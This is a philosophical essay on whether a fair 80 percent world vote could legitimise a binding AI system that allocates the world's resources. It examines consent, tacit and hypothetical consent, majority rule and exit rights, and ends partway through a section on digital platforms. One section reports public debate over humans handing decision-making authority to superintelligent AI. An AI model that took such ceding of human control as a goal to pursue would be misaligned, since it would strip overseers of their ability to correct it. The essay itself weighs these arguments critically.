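# Majority approval, consent and the legitimacy of a global AI system that manages resources

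## The question and the case used to test it

Political legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce decisions that bind other people. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in relation to states, asking what gives a parliament or a king the right to tax, command and punish, and whether the people they rule have a duty to obey. The same questions apply to anything that can bind people without asking each of them first, including an artificial intelligence that allocated the world's resources. If most of humanity had voted for such a system, would the vote give it the right to rule the people who had voted against it?

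### The test case

The test case is a hypothetical AI system, called the managing system, that allocates energy, food, water, land and computing power across the world. Its allocations are binding, so a government or a farmer who takes more water than the system assigned faces penalties. Before the system starts work, every adult in the world votes on it, and 80 percent vote yes.

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026. The figures come in five-year age bands, so counting three-fifths of the 15-to-19 band as minors gives an estimate of about 5.9 billion people aged 18 or over. This is consistent with an earlier calculation from the same UN series, *how many children under 5 worldwide* (2024), which put 2,413 million people under 18 in a 2024 population of 8,162 million, leaving about 5.75 billion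 adults.

Eighty percent of 5.9 billion adults is about 4.7 billion people in favour. That leaves 1.2 billion dissenters, who voted against the managing system but are still bound by it. If they formed a country, it would be the third most populous, after India and China. Another 2.4 billion people are children and have no vote, though the system will also decide how much food and water reaches them. The yes voters are therefore 80 percent of adults but only about 57 percent of everyone alive.

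The case has two versions because "a system that manages resources" could mean something modest or something close to a world government, and a verdict on one may not apply to the other.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What the system allocates | A limited set of resources | All major resources |
| What it takes to repeal it | A simple majority | 80 percent |
| Later votes | A fresh vote every ten years | None scheduled |
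| Opt-outs | Some | None |

The repeal rules differ more than their percentages suggest. To end the system in Version A, the dissenters have to win over about 1.8 billion people, a little more than a third of those who voted yes. In Version B, they have to win over 3.5 billion, or three-quarters of those who voted yes, and they have no promise of a repeal vote.

### Acceptance, legitimacy, authority and justice

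In ordinary political life, some of these four notions can apply without the others, and the same would be true of an AI system that manages resources. Arguments about political power often fail to distinguish them.

A power has acceptance when people regard it as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber called this "legitimacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that every system of authority rests on such a belief among its participants, and that the belief has three main sources: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the rules. He wanted to explain why some political orders are more stable than others, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the belief is correct. Most philosophers use "legitimacy" for a standard that a power meets or fails to meet regardless of what its subjects think. Nearly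 everyone may accept a usurper's grandson as king, but their acceptance doesn't settle whether he has a right to rule.

Some theorists do not draw this distinction so sharply. The political theorist David Beetham agreed that belief alone does not make power legitimate, but he thought the test was whether one could justify the power in terms of its subjects' own beliefs. On that view, even after 4.7 billion yes votes, one would still have to ask what those voters and the people they outvoted think entitles a ruler to rule, and whether the managing system meets that standard.

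The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes several things that "legitimate authority" can mean. The thinnest is moral justification for using force. An army that occupies territory after a just war may rightly keep order by threats, even though the inhabitants have no duty to obey it and may even be justified in trying to escape. In a fuller sense, authority is the power to create duties to obey. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent, because one must comply with a command that came from the right source even if one doubts its merits. For example, a batter must accept being called out even if he thinks the umpire misjudged the pitch.

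Experts also have a kind of authority, which philosophers call theoretical. A hydrologist's judgment gives a farmer reason to believe something about a river, but the farmer is free to ignore it. Political authority is usually considered practical, meaning that it gives people reasons to act. The two are easy to confuse when the proposed ruler is a very capable machine. A managing system might predict rivers better than any hydrologist and still have no standing to order a farmer to shut off a pump. Showing that the system is usually right establishes its theoretical authority, but establishing practical authority takes further argument.

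Justice concerns what institutions do to people, especially how they share out benefits and burdens. Philosophers dispute how it relates to legitimacy. John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so institutions can be legitimate and unjust, but never just and illegitimate. Philip Pettit thinks either can exist without the other. For Pettit, a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. If a foreign power conquered a country and gave it a model tax code, Pettit could describe the result as a just arrangement that the conqueror had no right to impose. Rawls would presumably reply that an order without political rights was never fully just. On either view, a fair allocation of the world's water would not by itself show that the AI system was entitled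 to make it.

The most familiar gap is between legitimacy and wisdom. If a freely elected parliament, acting within its powers, passes a fuel subsidy that will waste a great deal of money, opponents can call the law a mistake and campaign for its repeal, but meanwhile they still owe the taxes that pay for it. Defenders of the managing system can cite this example with some justification. If an unwise law can bind people, then a critic who shows only that the system allocates fertiliser badly has not shown that it lacks the right to allocate it.

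So the vote directly establishes one of the four things, that 80 percent of adults approve, and this is strong evidence of acceptance. Whether the vote also makes the system legitimate, or gives the people who voted no a duty to obey, depends on what one thinks a vote can do.

### Procedural and substantive views

On a procedural view, a decision is legitimate because of the way people reached it. On a substantive view, its content matters too, and may matter more. Suppose that, after a fair vote, the AI system halves the water supply of a dry farming district because the same water grows more food elsewhere. A strict proceduralist will point out that the people of the district had the same vote as everyone else and lost. Someone with a substantive view will want to know whether those people can go on living there and whether anything makes up for their loss.

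Few of the classic positions are at either extreme. Jean-Jacques Rousseau is close to the procedural end, since for him legitimacy arises from the democratic justification of laws. John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, combined the two. He held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, but that consent is not enough. A ruler who suspends natural law (the moral law that for Locke binds people before there is any state) is illegitimate whatever the subjects have agreed to. Some interpreters argue that on Locke's account consent is not even necessary, and that its absence is only a sign that something is wrong.

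The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an account of authority that doesn't depend on a vote. According to his "normal justification thesis", one party normally has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that already apply to him by following the first party's directives than by relying on his own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "service conception", after Raz's own phrase. Taken alone, the thesis implies that a managing system would have authority if it reliably helped people do what they already had reason to do, even with 10 percent support, and would lack it otherwise, even with 100 percent. Anyone who thinks the 80 percent vote matters in its own right therefore rejects this view, at least in its simplest form.

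Comparing Versions A and B helps show what a given procedural view implies. Both rest on the same vote with the same result. If legitimacy requires only a fair vote, the two versions are equally legitimate, and the missing opt-outs in Version B are just a feature that voters knew about and chose. But Version B also fixes the procedure for every later decision about the system, and that procedure lets 21 percent of adults keep in place what 79 percent want to end. Someone who cares about fair procedures may object that this one is unfair, even if the vote that adopted it was fair. People who judge legitimacy by procedure can therefore disagree about Version B among themselves, as well as with people who judge it by results.

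### The claim under test

The strongest form of the claim is that if 80 percent of the world's adults approve the managing system in a fair vote, no moral objection to imposing it remains.

In this case, a fair vote is one in which each adult has one vote and a secret ballot, nobody threatens or bribes the voters, and the voters have accurate information. The case also assumes that the system then does what the ballot described. These generous assumptions rule out the easy objections, such as that somebody rigged the count or that the voters didn't know what they were getting, so the claim depends on the moral force of approval itself.

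Read this way, the claim has appeal. It counts every adult equally and requires far more than the bare majority that settles most elections, and the alternative seems to let 1.2 billion people hold back 4.7 billion. Dissenters also remain free to think the decision foolish and to work for its repeal, though on this view they have no valid complaint about having to go along in the meantime.

It is nonetheless a very strong claim, because a single remaining objection would refute it. Such an objection would not refute several weaker claims, for instance that a fair vote is a weighty reason in favour of the system, or that nobody may impose the system without one. The strong claim may also be true for Version A but not for Version B. And it goes beyond what the usual democratic theory of authority supports. In the version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a democratic assembly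 has legitimate authority because it treats every citizen as an equal in making law, but that authority has limits, and the strong claim includes none.

### The question in current debate

The managing system is imaginary, but people who run AI companies have publicly discussed similar ones. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how well things might go with powerful AI. Near the end, he considers what happens when AI becomes so capable and cheap that most human work loses its economic value. He writes that the present economic setup will then no longer make sense and that society will need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy. One possibility he lists is a large universal basic income. Another is a capitalist economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people according to "what the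 AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", with the judgment ultimately derived from human values. He also mentions a reputation currency from science fiction called Whuffie points, and the chance that human labour stays valuable.

The passage is a single sentence in a list of guesses, and Amodei warns that all the options have "tons of possible problems" and that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are possible and have to be prevented. It describes many AI systems trading with one another, whereas the test case has a single allocator with powers of enforcement, and it does not specify who would authorise the arrangement. But machines would still decide what people receive and why. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, objects to this because the arrangement seems to cast the AIs as parents who look after their human children's material needs and decide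 how to reward or punish them. This objection concerns people's standing, so it would apply even if everyone received plenty.

On 25 November 2026, Axios ran a report by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, on a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that people should give up part of their decision-making to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People who knew of the company's internal discussions told Axios of a consensus "among some employees" that humans will safely hand authority to such systems, and often should, instead of struggling to stay in control. There is little evidence of how many people hold this view, since the sources are anonymous and "some employees" could mean a dozen. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control in public and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

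The report's account of public statements is better supported. Amodei had told the *New York Times* in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Executives at other companies had objected to the idea, including Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta and wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect a handover, but that they do not all think it would be good. A prediction that authority will pass to machines is therefore not necessarily a recommendation.

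Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as calling the idea of handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He had mixed views on letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that he compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-determination.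 The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story.

Amodei's distinction puts the managing system on the governance side, though only just. Working out how much grain a region needs is a task, but deciding that the region will get that much, and enforcing it against people who object, is governing. The reply does not fully settle the test case, however, because Amodei rejects efficiency as a ground for handing over power, and the system's defender appeals to a vote instead. Amodei also wrote that a constant theme of his essays is the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes", and a fair ballot of all the world's adults seems a clear example of one. In Version A that process continues, with a vote every ten years that can end the system. In Version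 B people use it once, to set up something that a later majority cannot remove. Amodei's phrase can be read as allowing the first and forbidding the second, but he does not spell this out.

The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the phrase left out an earlier question, which is whether to build the technology at all. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process for so transformative a technology would start with that question, and that Amodei and his competitors have already answered it for everyone else. Lovely is also confident that no public would vote to build it. That prediction needs its own evidence, but the complaint about timing does not depend on it. The complaint also applies to the test case, because a small number of companies will have decided what sort of managing system is on offer by the time 5.9 billion adults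 vote on one.

A petition from the previous year had already tried to move public approval earlier in the sequence. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a statement organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, with signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The version posted by the institute, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

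The statement is about building superintelligence and the test case is about putting an AI system in charge of something, but the statement's logic applies to both. It makes approval necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, because it also requires scientific consensus. Strictly speaking, it does not commit its signatories to lifting the ban even if both conditions are met. A person could therefore sign it and still consistently reject the strongest claim about the managing system.

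The call for a prohibition also doesn't specify what percentage of the public would count as buy-in, or whose public it means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, works out how such a prohibition might operate and places it under an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, which is very different from a ballot of the world's adults. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, refers instead to consent in its press release, *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, where it complains that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". A population can have more or less buy-in, whereas consent is ordinarily given or withheld by each person, and 1.2 billion people in the test case have withheld it.

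## Consent, and why a vote does not supply it

Consent changes what other people may do to us. A neighbour who drives off in your car is stealing it unless you agreed to lend it. If the 1.2 billion dissenters had consented to the managing system, they would have little to complain about. They voted no, so they seem not to have consented. But philosophers have proposed several ways in which a person can count as having consented without saying yes, and a defender of the system could try applying each of them to the dissenters.

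### What makes consent valid

Agreement does not always have this effect. For example, a signature given at gunpoint does not transfer a house. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a paper on how software agents should handle permission, Singh (2022) collects the usual criteria from law and philosophy. The person consenting must communicate the agreement, act without coercion, have true and complete beliefs about the matter, and be of age, mentally fit and paying attention. The party receiving consent must not have misled or subjugated them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the political philosopher Lazar (2022) adds that people can withdraw consent, and that it counts only if they had a reasonable alternative to giving it.

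These criteria are roughly knowledge, freedom, competence and a real option to refuse. The test case assumes the first three but does not provide the fourth. A patient who declines an operation does not have it, but a voter who rejects the managing system is still subject to it if enough other people accept it.

Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024), which is about the power of digital platforms, treats this as a general limit on consent. If a person reasonably believes that enough others will agree to something whatever she does, her agreement has no moral effect. It shows only that she would rather have the thing with the small benefits of agreeing than without them. This applies to yes voters as much as to dissenters, though it may be too strict for yes voters. Someone can sincerely promise to obey a system that would have governed her anyway, just as a man can volunteer for an army that was about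 to conscript him, but the dissenters made no such promise.

### Locke's two steps

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke derives majority rule from individual consent in two steps. People begin in a state of nature, with no common government, and each person leaves it by agreeing to unite with others in a community. The majority may then act for the whole community, and every member must abide by its decisions.

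Locke gives three reasons for the second step. A community is one body and can only move one way, so it must go where the greater force carries it. If members had to follow only the decisions they personally agreed with, they would be as free as before and their compact would mean nothing. And a community that needed everyone's agreement for each decision could hardly act, and Locke thought it would not last a day, because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and those who attend have different opinions and interests.

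These are good reasons for majority rule among people who have already joined a community, but they give the majority no power over anyone who has not joined. Locke says that any number of people may form a community because this does not injure the freedom of the rest, who stay as they were. On his terms, the 4.7 billion yes voters could unite under a managing system and pool their own land and water, but they could not bring in the other 1.2 billion by outvoting them. The test case has a majority decision but lacks the step Locke puts before it, in which each person consents to join the community.

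The repeal rule in Version B has the same gap. Locke allows a community to require more than a simple majority, but only if its members expressly agreed to that. The dissenters did not agree that it should take 80 percent of the world's adults to end the system.

A defender could answer that nearly everyone already belongs to a state, and that states could join on behalf of their citizens. That argument may be more promising, but the system's legitimacy would then depend on the decisions of some two hundred governments, and the worldwide count of adults would no longer matter.

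### Tacit consent

Locke knew that most people never formally promise to obey their government. He distinguished express consent, which a person gives knowingly and freely by word or sign, from tacit consent, which others infer from the person's conduct. For Locke, anyone who owns land under a government, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as he does so. By that standard, the dissenters would consent to the managing system by eating the food it allocated.

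For Locke, though, a person who has consented only tacitly may give up his land and go elsewhere. While he stays, he must obey the country's laws, but only an express promise can make him a member of its society. He is like a foreigner who lives his whole life under another country's laws and protection without becoming a subject. So even if eating the system's food did bind the dissenters to its rules, it would not make them members of the community whose majority may decide for them.

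The best case for tacit consent starts from ordinary examples. If the chair of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections, a member who says nothing has agreed to the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how one might extend this to residents of a state. Anyone who benefits from public order can see that it depends on general obedience, and that other people expect him to obey too. If he stays and keeps taking the benefits, others can reasonably treat him as having accepted the terms.

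The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against the view that people consent to a government by staying in its country. In *Of the Original Contract*, he asks whether a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave. Hume says such a person consents no more than a man who stays on a ship consents to the captain's authority, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

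The example is less decisive than it looks. People often agree to things because the alternative is terrible, and we still hold them to it. Soldiers who surrender on terms, for instance, have to keep the terms. The sleeping man's position also seems bad partly because someone wronged him by carrying him aboard, whereas a state does not wrong a child by already existing when the child is born. But this reply helps an old state more than it helps the managing system, because the system's dissenters were adults who refused before it began. Whether imposing the system on them anyway wrongs them is the point in dispute, so a defender cannot assume that it doesn't.

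Hume also argues that we can infer consent only where a person believes that the matter depends on his choice, and that it would be absurd to infer a choice which he "expressly, in this case, renounces and disclaims". Hume was thinking of people who believe they owe allegiance by birth, but the description fits someone who has voted "no" even better.

The philosopher A. John Simmons has probably done more than anyone in recent decades to persuade other philosophers that consent does not explain political duty. Notes titled *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quote his view that acts of consent are deliberate and voluntary, and that their understood purpose is to change people's rights. He says conduct counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it as a sign of agreement, people know when and how to give the sign, and dissent is easy and does not have ruinous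 consequences. Silence in a boardroom meets these conditions, but living in a country does not, because nobody announces a time to object and most people who stay do not intend to grant anyone a right by staying. Eating is an even weaker sign of consent, because people would have to starve to express dissent.

The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer found a further problem. Suppose a window washer swings in through the boardroom window, proposes a date for the meeting and asks for objections. The members' silence would commit them to nothing, because the window washer has no business proposing dates. Silence can count as consent only if the person asking had the standing to ask. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this problem also applies to express consent, and imagining a state of nature, where anyone may make a proposal, avoids it. But governments and owners already have claims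 on the world's rivers and fields, so whoever organised the world ballot would need some right to put them to a vote.

### Hypothetical and normative consent

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they ever gave it. Rawls based his theory of justice on such an agreement. The idea is useful here because some people refuse good arrangements out of spite or confusion, and it seems wrong for their refusal to count as much as a considered one.

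The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A tenant who would have signed a lease if the landlord had offered one does not owe the rent. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, agrees that hypothetical consent cannot create a political obligation but argues that it can make political power legitimate. One possible reason is that an arrangement everyone would accept under fair conditions may have some merit, which could help to justify enforcing it even though nobody has promised anything. On this view, the managing system might have a right to enforce its allocations while dissenters had no duty, based on agreement, to obey them.

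Even this much is hard to establish in the test case. The voters already had accurate information, so a defender cannot claim that the dissenters would have voted yes if they had known the facts. He would have to imagine them as different in other ways, perhaps more impartial or less attached to their farms, and the more he changes them, the less the result applies to the 1.2 billion people who actually refused. The vote also becomes irrelevant, because what people would accept under ideal conditions doesn't depend on how many of them voted yes.

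The philosopher David Estlund proposed a different idea, which he calls normative consent. Most people accept that an agreement to do something seriously immoral is void, so a hired killer has no duty to carry out his contract. Estlund asks whether a wrongful refusal can be void in the same way. In his example, an airliner has crashed and many passengers can still be saved if the survivors work together. A flight attendant takes charge, and the rescue is going reasonably well but needs nearly everyone she calls on. One survivor refuses to take her orders. Estlund suggests that this refusal has no effect because it is wrong, so the survivor has the same duty to follow her orders as if he had agreed.

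The main objection is that a void refusal does not amount to an agreement. When someone's consent is void, we conclude that it has no moral effect and leaves everyone's rights as they were, not that he has refused. By the same reasoning, a void refusal should also leave everyone's rights unchanged. Perhaps the attendant may keep asking him, when a valid refusal would require her to leave him alone.

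Even if Estlund is right, the defender would have to show that every one of the 1.2 billion refusals was wrong. This is easy in the crash case, because lives are at stake within minutes, the plan is working, and the attendant's authority ends with the rescue. Version A would come fairly close during a worldwide harvest failure that only a common plan could relieve. Version B is much harder to defend this way, because a person could gladly accept rationing for a winter and still have good reason to refuse a system with no later vote. And if a refusal is void because it is wrong, it would be just as void if 90 percent of voters had refused. So the 80 percent approval might be evidence that the plan is good, but it wouldn't be what binds the rest.

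### Taking part in the vote

So far nothing has depended on the fact that the dissenters voted. Many people would think this settles the matter, because someone who enters a contest should accept losing it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every dissenter took part in the vote.
2. Anyone who takes part in a vote agrees to be bound by its result.
3. So every dissenter agreed to be bound by the result.
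4. Anyone who has agreed to be bound by a result has no moral complaint when others enforce it.
5. So no dissenter has a moral complaint about the managing system.

The first premise is true in the test case, where every adult votes, though hundreds of millions of people would not vote in a real ballot. The fourth is too strong, because an agreement to something seriously immoral is not binding, and a voter who accepted the procedure could still object to some of its possible outcomes. But the argument fails mainly at the second premise.

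That premise is true of some votes. If six friends vote on where to eat, the one who wanted noodles can't complain much when they all go for pizza, because he could have gone home instead. Dourado, in *The ethics of not voting*, describes a case where staying out is not an option. Gunmen are about to kill a man's daughter, and they offer to spare her if he rolls a hundred dice and they all come up ones. He rolls because there is nothing else he can do, but he has not consented to her death or to letting dice decide it. Powell similarly compares voting for the least bad candidate to handing one's wallet to a mugger.

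These examples show that people sometimes take part in a procedure only because it is their one chance to affect what happens to them, and a dissenter may well have voted for that reason. A fair ballot is not a robbery, and the examples do not show that it resembles one. Powell also points out that if voting and not voting both count as consent, then nothing counts as refusing.

Ramelet (2020), in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, drew on studies of electoral behaviour and found that voters' motives vary so much that one can learn whether they consent only by asking them. She distinguishes consent to the people who rule, to elections as a procedure, and to membership in the political community. Someone who votes against the managing system has not agreed to be ruled by it, but his ballot does not show whether he accepts the vote as a fair way to decide or thinks the world had no right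 to vote on his water at all. By "consent" Ramelet means only that a person inwardly accepts being governed. If a vote does not show that, it can hardly show a promise to obey, which is a stronger commitment.

The argument is stronger if it treats seeking to vote, rather than voting, as the sign of consent, because a person who applies for a place on the electoral roll is asking for a member's share in the decision. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as a lawyer would and concludes that express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote. He takes tacit consent to be a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can defeat. Suppose the organisers of the world ballot required people to enrol first, and the form stated plainly that enrolling meant accepting the result. The second premise would then be much closer to the truth,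 since everyone would understand what enrolling meant.

But someone who declined to enrol would still come under the managing system, and she would have given up her vote against it. The organisers could fix this by leaving people who did not enrol outside the system, which would supply Locke's first step. Version A goes some way towards this with its opt-outs, depending on what people must give up to use them, and Version B does not attempt it.

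### If only unanimous consent will do

A defender of the managing system can fairly object that no government meets this standard, since no country has the consent of all its adults. Hume pointed out that in the English revolution of 1688 a majority of seven hundred people changed the monarch for nearly ten million, and that anyone who refused to submit to the new king faced punishment. A ballot of 5.9 billion adults seems much closer to popular consent. If the dissenters can reject the managing system because they never agreed to it, it seems that they can reject their own parliaments too.

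Some philosophers accept this result. Philosophical anarchism is the view that no existing state has legitimate authority, and perhaps that none could. In 1970 Robert Paul Wolff defended it by arguing that each person has a duty of autonomy, which is a duty to judge for himself what is right in each case and act on that judgment. In his view, someone who does a thing merely because the state commands it neglects this duty, so it is incompatible with a duty to obey.

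Simmons argues that each person has a right not to have others impose duties of obedience on him, and that only his own consent can waive it. States also make demands on people who have not consented, and perhaps could not avoid doing so in practice, so they lack the authority they claim. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons denies that this conclusion refutes the theory. He says it is unclear why an otherwise acceptable account should count as a failure merely because it conflicts with what we already believed. People have often felt bound to those who had no claim on them, and he gives the example of a political prisoner whose tormentors brainwash him until he feels exactly the obligations they want.

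Simmons's conclusion is also less radical than it sounds. On his view, murder would still be wrong, and people would often have to do what a just law requires because it is just. *What If There Are No Political Obligations?*, a reply to Simmons in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, argues that ordinary moral duties would require most of what people expect political obligations to require.

This does not help the managing system's defender. If the anarchists are right, the system has no right to rule, just as no existing state does. A dissenter might have good moral reasons not to waste water, but the system's order would not give her another.

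Other philosophers reject the premise that authority requires consent. Followers of Raz's service conception reply to Wolff that it can be wrong to insist on one's own judgment when following a directive would serve one's duties better. Simmons compares the state to Amnesty International, which does good work but cannot demand dues from people who have not joined. Raz's followers reply that justice leaves many details open, such as the exact rules of property, and people can treat each other justly only if they follow the same rules. For example, two farmers on one river need a single division of the water, and neither can make up for ignoring it by giving money to a good cause elsewhere.

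This is a strong argument for having some common rule, and it explains why a free rider cannot escape his share of the burdens just by withholding consent. It gives less support to a new ruler, because where existing law already divides the river tolerably well, the farmers have a common rule and the argument supports keeping it.

Another option is to treat consent as a matter of degree. Ramelet follows the philosopher Amanda Greene, who holds that a regime becomes more legitimate as more of its people consent to it because they judge that it governs well. If the yes votes expressed consent of that kind, 80 percent would give the system a high degree of legitimacy, and no single person would have a veto. But Simmons objects to theories that base legitimacy on approving attitudes, because a state could then make itself more legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. It is also unclear how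 the approval of 4.7 billion people could impose a duty on someone who does not approve.

Hume concluded that consent is the best foundation of government where it exists, but that it has very rarely existed, so government must also have some other foundation. A defender of the managing system can say the same, but must then give up the claim that the dissenters consented and explain what the vote provides instead.

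### Consenting at other people's expense

Suppose each of the 4.7 billion yes voters gave valid consent. A yes voter can agree to a smaller water ration for herself, but it is less clear how she can agree to one for a farmer on another continent.

Lazar raises this problem about digital platforms. When someone shares her data with a company, the company can use it to draw conclusions about other people who never agreed to share theirs. He doubts that her consent can justify this use of her data, because "we ourselves lack authority to sign others up" to bear the burdens.

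Lazar's objection needs some limit, since almost everything people do leaves somebody worse off. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, and nobody thinks it needs the old baker's permission. The objection is convincing only where people have a right not to be made worse off in that way without their agreement. The old baker has no such right, but someone punished for drawing water they had a right to use the year before plausibly does.

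If one person who votes yes cannot sign away the farmer's water, neither can 4.7 billion who each consent only for themselves. In *Lecture I*, however, Lazar argues that where power serves collective goods, its authority should rest on the support of the group concerned, and that the community subject to a power must authorise it through democratic procedures. A shared river is plausibly such a good, so this is a serious argument for holding a ballot. But it treats the vote as the act of a community, done in the name of everyone who voted, including those who voted no. A defender would have to show that the world's adults form a community that can act in this way.

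## Whether freedom to leave can replace consent

A defender of the managing system who cannot show that dissenters consented to it might instead propose letting them leave. People don't usually ask whether a chess club's members consented to its rules, because members can stop going. If people could leave the managing system as easily, it would no longer bind those who left, and those who stayed would have much less reason to complain.

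Exit means leaving a system's reach without losing more than one can reasonably bear. Besides legal permission to go, a person needs a place where the system does not apply and where others will let her in. She has to know about it and be able to get there without giving up everything she has. Nobody may punish her for going, for instance by seizing her house or harassing relatives who stay. Many East Germans knew a good deal about West Germany, which would have taken them in, but border guards shot people who tried to cross. Poverty can keep people from leaving even where there are no guards, as it does Hume's peasant.

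### Exit and voice

The vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a union or a government gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside by complaining, campaigning or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could leave. Hirschman thought that exit could weaken voice. If the parents who are angriest about a bad state school move their children to private ones, the school loses its most persistent critics, and its managers may welcome that.

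The political theorist Mark Warren is more hopeful about exit. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), he argues that theorists of democracy have concentrated on giving members an effective say and have left exit to economists. He thinks the right and a real ability to leave can give people power without much effort, especially people who have no voice. Everyone may get a turn to speak at a town meeting, but in larger groups it takes education, time and organisation to be heard, and people without these mostly stay silent. This problem is about as bad as it can be in an electorate of 5.9 billion. A dissenter's vote in Version A's ten-yearly ballot will almost never change the result, but leaving would change her own situation at once. Warren thinks people need more than permission to leave, so he wants governments to pay for alternatives, as they do when they give parents school vouchers.

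Some political scientists go further and argue that people's demands have no power unless they can leave. In a formal model that William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published in 2017, a government gives way to a citizen only if it needs her to stay and she could realistically leave. They give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. If the model is right, people who cannot leave the AI system will have no influence over it.

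But the model assumes that the government already knows how its policies affect people, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Without those assumptions, people who cannot leave can still have some influence. If a ruler multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can respond by giving up water, so people who would otherwise have coped separately may protest together. The ruler may learn something new from even a small protest. Prisoners sometimes get better food by rioting, and protest could likewise make the managing system more responsive to its dissenters, though it would not give the system a right to rule them.

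### Communities that people may leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick made the freedom to leave central to his account of the good society. He argued that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all, so he proposed a framework in which anyone may found any kind of community, whether socialist, religious or commercial, as long as nobody has to join and everyone may leave. He thought such a community may impose rules on its members that no state may impose on its citizens.

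Nozick began with a thought experiment in which each person can imagine a world into existence, and everyone in that world can leave it for one they imagine themselves. Anyone underpaid or bullied in one world would leave for a better one, so a world could last only if it treated each member about as well as any other world would. He knew that people cannot create real communities at will, that moving between them is expensive, and that some communities keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore allowed for a central authority that would, among other things, enforce the right to leave.

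The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies on exit even more heavily. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as a collection of groups that need not be free internally. In his view, a group has authority over a member because she goes along with it when she could leave. He holds that having a lot to lose may affect whether she decides to leave, but not whether she is free to. His later essay *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) says that the nature and scope of a right of exit depend on the group, the society she hopes to enter, and her own role and status.

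Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a merely formal right to leave would fail the people it was meant to protect, because those who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and are raised to see obedience as part of who they are. A woman in this position may have no income and no idea how she would live elsewhere, and she may lose her children if she leaves. She also has less influence at home, because everyone knows she will not leave.

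Okin's point applies to the managing system with little change. If the system halves a farmer's water ration, the farmer has a strong reason to leave but has lost the income that would have paid for the move. Kukathas would worry that making exit affordable for everyone requires a powerful state, which could threaten freedom more than the groups do. This is a serious reply on behalf of a small religious community, but it does not defend the managing system, which is itself a central power far stronger than any state.

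### Leaving a digital platform

Companies already govern very large numbers of people by computer. Their defenders often argue that users who dislike how a social network treats them can join another or start their own, so its owners need no further right to make the rules. Lazar rejects this "ease of exit" defence in his lecture on digital platforms.

He argues that consent counts only where there is a reasonable alternative, so a choice between two awful regimes gives authority to neither. At least one of the alternatives must therefore be well governed, and something other than people's freedom to leave it must explain why it is.

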